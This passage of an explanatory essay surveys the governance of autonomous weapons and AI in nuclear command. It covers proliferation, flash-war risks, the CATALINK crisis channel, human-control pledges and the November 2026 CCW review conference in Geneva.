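### Do weaker states and armed groups gain most?

Sauer expects autonomy to spread quickly because it is mostly software, which people can steal or copy for almost nothing. When he wrote, he already counted 38 countries with armed drones, as well as groups such as Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State.

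Feldstein says that in Sudan's civil war, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, used Chinese-made drones from the United Arab Emirates to help capture the city of El Fasher. The group also used drones to strike Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from any territory it held. These were large military drones from a wealthy state, not cheap ones that the group had built itself, and Feldstein does not suggest that they chose their own targets. The army had also used foreign drones when it retook the capital.

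Large industrial states may gain even more. Azhnyuk says that Ukraine made 4 million small attack drones in a year and estimates that China could make 4 billion. Cheap autonomy would probably let weak groups do more damage than they can now, but that doesn't mean they would win. Strong states may not be safer either. Hansen and Sauer (2019) concluded that greater autonomy in weapons would bring the United States no net gain in security in the medium or long run.

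### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

The chapter list includes an eight-minute segment on whether autonomy is like nuclear weapons. One similarity is the risk to strategic stability. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) draws on the Cold War to argue that autonomous weapons would lead to an arms race and make crises more dangerous by rewarding whoever strikes first.

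Conventional drones can also threaten nuclear forces directly. Sauer suggests that swarms could help find mobile missile launchers. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to damage Russian long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons.

Autonomous weapons are harder to control by treaty than missiles. American and Soviet negotiators could agree on how to count missiles, but an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it selects its own targets, and a software update could add or remove that ability overnight. Autonomous weapons also need no rare materials, as FLI's 2015 letter warned. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Its maker, Nvidia, denies selling it in Russia but says it can't trace resales. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise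 missile, and that the computer's markings show it was made well after Western export restrictions began.

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while an attacker would need enormous numbers of small drones to kill as many people. That difference makes autonomous weapons easier to use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a government can try out an autonomous drone in an ordinary attack without expecting a catastrophe.

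### Flash wars

Sauer fears that autonomous weapons could interact much as trading programs do on stock exchanges. Those programs react to one another within milliseconds and sometimes cause a "flash crash", in which prices collapse before anyone understands why. Scharre calls the equivalent with weapons a "flash war".

Two warships in a standoff 30 kilometres apart, both with their weapons set to automatic, could start firing at each other by mistake. A surveillance drone from the first ship might fly too close to the second, whose system misidentifies it as a missile and shoots it down. The first ship's system then treats this as an attack and fires back. An anti-ship missile travelling at 300 metres a second would arrive in 100 seconds, so the officers would have only that long to work out what had happened. Today's missile-defence guns couldn't start this exchange alone because they fire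 only at what is coming towards them, but the danger arises when a system is also allowed to attack the ship it identifies as the attacker.

Sauer cites a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2020. Players set their forces to fully automatic to show resolve. In one case of inadvertent escalation, the systems responded with force when the players had not intended to use any. One wargame can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

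The war in Ukraine offers little evidence about whether a flash war could happen. Most drones there have pilots, and a drone takes minutes to reach its target, so events move far more slowly than on a stock exchange. Russia and Ukraine are also already at war, whereas a flash war would matter most between states that are not yet fighting, such as the United States and China. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre points out that war has no equivalent. To create one, both governments would have to switch off their weapons at the same moment, each trusting the other to do the same.

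## What limits have been proposed, and what have governments agreed?

Most proposals about nuclear weapons are for smaller steps that governments can take even if they don't trust each other enough to switch off their weapons together. The Future of Life Institute lists policy measures for decreasing nuclear risk as the last chapter of Docker's second interview with Boulanin. In SIPRI's 2020 report, Boulanin and his colleagues urged governments to teach officials what AI can and can't do, be more open about its use in their nuclear forces, work together on its safety problems and discuss firm limits.

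A government could be more open by announcing, for example, that it will keep machine learning out of the equipment that transmits launch orders. Nobody could easily check this, since no nuclear state is likely to let a rival inspect that equipment, but the rival's officials would be a little less uncertain.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), on which Boulanin gave feedback, also discusses where states should hold such talks. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, already meet as a group. A deal among them would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but in a larger forum more governments could object.

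### CATALINK

Reiner makes a more concrete proposal, CATALINK, which is meant to give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a shared channel. Existing nuclear hotlines connect only two governments at a time, but a crisis could easily involve more. He says in the Future of Life Institute transcript that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the United States, Britain, France and almost certainly China would be involved, and their leaders would have no secure way to talk all at once.

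The system has three parts. The Puck is a simple device for sending text messages. The Broker connects it to whatever network a state prefers, such as satellites or mobile phones. The ROCCS is a backup for use when an attack has destroyed the other networks. Reiner thinks this would probably happen in a war, because communications are usually among the first targets. The ROCCS would be a mesh network, in which each device passes messages to its neighbours, so a message can take another route if some devices fail.

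The design is simple because complicated systems are harder to secure. Reiner's institute also wanted to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Such proofs are more practical for a small messaging program than for a modern phone.

By October 2022 Switzerland and Germany were funding the project, which was still a prototype. Reiner said the obstacle was more political than technical because officials are incredulous when a Californian nonprofit offers their president a device for nuclear crises. That explanation fits the Puck better than the ROCCS, which he called an incredibly complex technical challenge. A leader must also be willing to answer, and Reiner complained that China doesn't pick up the phone. He also said that politicians had sometimes used the American-Soviet hotline to manipulate the other side.

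CATALINK could still help with the kind of accident described earlier, in which a model misidentifies a weather balloon as a missile and bombers go on alert. The government that raised the alert could explain the mistake in one message. Its rival might not believe the message, but would have more information than the bombers' movements alone.

### Pledges on nuclear launch decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council, describes this history in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House, recalls on the same podcast that when he suggested such a pledge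 in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let a machine decide.

China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi wouldn't call this an agreement, since the two governments published the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, but he counts it as a win by the standards of arms control between them. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Russia, which has Perimeter and the nuclear torpedo, is the only one of the five recognised nuclear states without such a pledge.

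The American pledge covers actions critical to "informing" the president, which could include early warning, but the statement with China covers only the decision itself. Under that statement, either country could let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises an FLI-funded workshop where 30 officials and experts discussed AI in NC3. They reported that AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. They knew of no official American guidance for judging further uses, and found no shared understanding of what human control means in practice.

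McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 altogether, because it could greatly improve warning and detection. He wants to keep it out of the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is doubtful that the decision can be separated from the information behind it, because a president who sees only what software has selected may have little left to decide. Participants in the workshop suggested a more useful test, based on whether people have the time and the means to check the machine's output. A mechanic can do this when software predicts that a pump will fail, but it is much harder for an adviser who has three minutes to check a claim that an attack has begun.

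Vaddi points out another gap. A president might approve a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and leave autonomous weapons already in the region to find the individual missile launchers. A human would have made the decision without approving each target. No American nuclear delivery system works this way today, but Vaddi can imagine a military seeing advantages in such a system in 30 years.

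The Federation of American Scientists also recommends comparing AI with simpler ways to get the same benefit. AI might give a president more time to decide, but so might a change of policy. For example, a government that did not plan to fire its missiles before the enemy's arrived would have less need for software that detects an attack a minute sooner. This is probably the most practical of the workshop's recommendations, because a government could follow it without waiting for a rival to act.

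### What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Governments also disagree about how a rule on autonomous weapons should be worded. Docker and Sauer spent about five minutes on legal terminology before turning to politics, according to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list. In his 2021 paper, Sauer argues for a binding obligation to keep *meaningful human control* over the use of force, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that a person should understand what the weapon is likely to do, decide to use it in those particular circumstances and be answerable for the result. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out control by an officer who approves every target without looking.

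The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding that an area contains enough enemy vehicles to justify sending in a group of drones. Control suggests that someone can also limit or stop the drones after launch. A military that decides for itself what level of judgment is appropriate may also set that level very low.

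Sauer doesn't think one standard can fit every weapon, and he would require less control over a ship's missile-defence gun than over drones in a town. That seems right, but the disagreement then shifts to who decides how much control each situation requires.

Diplomats in Geneva tried to satisfy both camps with the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which appears in the draft text that ThePrint quoted in March 2026. An American official could emphasise "judgment", while an Austrian official could emphasise "control". The compromise made the text easier to accept but left open how much human involvement it would require.

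### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The two-part treaty that the ICRC and FLI support avoids part of this problem by specifically banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. States could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on the kinds of target, the area and length of an attack, and the number of strikes. Users would generally have to keep these weapons away from civilians and be able to intervene.

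Under these rules, a navy could keep its missile-defence guns. A drone that hunts soldiers would be illegal even if it never mistook a civilian for one. The ban on targeting people might not apply to the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, because if it did choose its own target, it was apparently looking for objects such as propane tanks. But using it beside a city petrol station would almost certainly break the restrictions that protect civilians.

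Some governments prefer a narrower agreement that would mainly restate existing law. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, so banning it again would change little. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be new. This difference caused much of the argument about wording in Geneva in November 2026.

### Why one state can block a decision

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The rule also applies to agendas and individual words, so a state can delay a discussion as well as block its result.

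The parties to the CCW have sometimes agreed by consensus to ban a weapon. In 1995 they outlawed lasers designed to blind people, which few armed forces had much need for. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, states that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true of rules on using weapons, though in 2003 the parties added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

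States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts was assigned to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the group's chair reminded delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. This meant they could write the contents before anyone decided whether the instrument would be binding.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the experts' draft in August and considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript. By then the United States and Russia had weakened the text considerably, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold is not a neutral observer,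 because he works for Lex International, which wants a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point.

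Løvold reports that by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not accepted. One suggestion was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". This matters because a CCW protocol binds the states that join it, while an instrument might be only a declaration. Delegates also argued over whether the new text would create rules or mainly clarify existing ones.

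The talks were due to end on Friday but went on through the night, and supporters of a treaty kept making concessions. At about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a protocol but still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate" and the reference was gone.

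The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will now continue until 2028. States have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and because they must decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block it.

### Why the two sides disagree

The governments resisting binding rules include some of the largest arms producers. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. On the ChinaTalk podcast, McGuire explains the American position. He expects armed forces will eventually need fully autonomous weapons, so he thinks promising never to have them would not be militarily viable. The United States has therefore preferred its own directive and non-binding frameworks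 for its allies. American officials have also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

Russia has long maintained that existing international humanitarian law is enough. In Geneva its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The legal argument has some merit, since the law of war applies to every weapon and already forbids attacks on civilians. But the law also requires commanders to judge an attack in advance, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. If a drone searches for six hours, the commander's judgment may be out of date long before the drone attacks. A new protocol could limit the length of the search, which existing law does not do.

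Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, saw the outcome as the start of a path to an agreement. In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the next two years should establish which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate. The new task goes further than the old one, because the experts previously only had to draft elements of an instrument and states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Brazil had helped lead the push for a binding treaty within a year, but its ambassador urged compromise because he thought ending with nothing would be worse.

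FLI was much more critical. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that consensus had produced "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years. FLI's Anna Hehir accused the minority of serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers". She gave no evidence with that remark, and the military reasons are enough to explain the resistance. Tegmark's criticism is better supported, because the agreement does not oblige any state to give up or restrict a weapon. A government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 could also reject "protocol" in 2028. Still, "empty" may be too strong if the talks produce a detailed text that other states can later use elsewhere.

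Companies can also set their own limits. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to penalise the AI company Anthropic unless it dropped restrictions on the military use of its model Claude, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the description of *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*. The dispute supports Hehir's call for international agreements insofar as one company's terms don't bind its competitors. But McGuire notes that Anthropic objected only because the technology wasn't ready, which is a weaker position than FLI's.

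### A treaty without the major powers?

After the conference, Løvold argued that states wanting binding rules would have to negotiate them outside the CCW. They could hold their own conference, as the states that banned antipersonnel mines did in 1997, or they could go through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later.

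Supporters would probably have enough votes in the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots reports that 161 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 156 backed another in 2025. The Assembly also held consultations on law, security and ethics in New York in May 2025. But voting for these resolutions did not commit states to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2025) says the second resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation". Some governments that voted for it might not accept a ban, especially if they expect to fight Russia.

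A treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel refused to join would not bind them, and Russia could go on using autonomous drones in Ukraine. The treaty could still affect what other countries buy, and therefore what exporters find worth making. It might also make the weapons less acceptable. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991.

Such a norm can also weaken, as the one against mines has. In 2024 the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and several European countries have since left the mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Autonomous weapons could be harder to give up than mines, because a drone that works under jamming is useful in both attack and defence. A treaty outside the CCW therefore seems more likely to restrain countries at peace than those at war or expecting one. It would still give its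 members binding rules, which they can't get from the CCW while Russia and the United States object.
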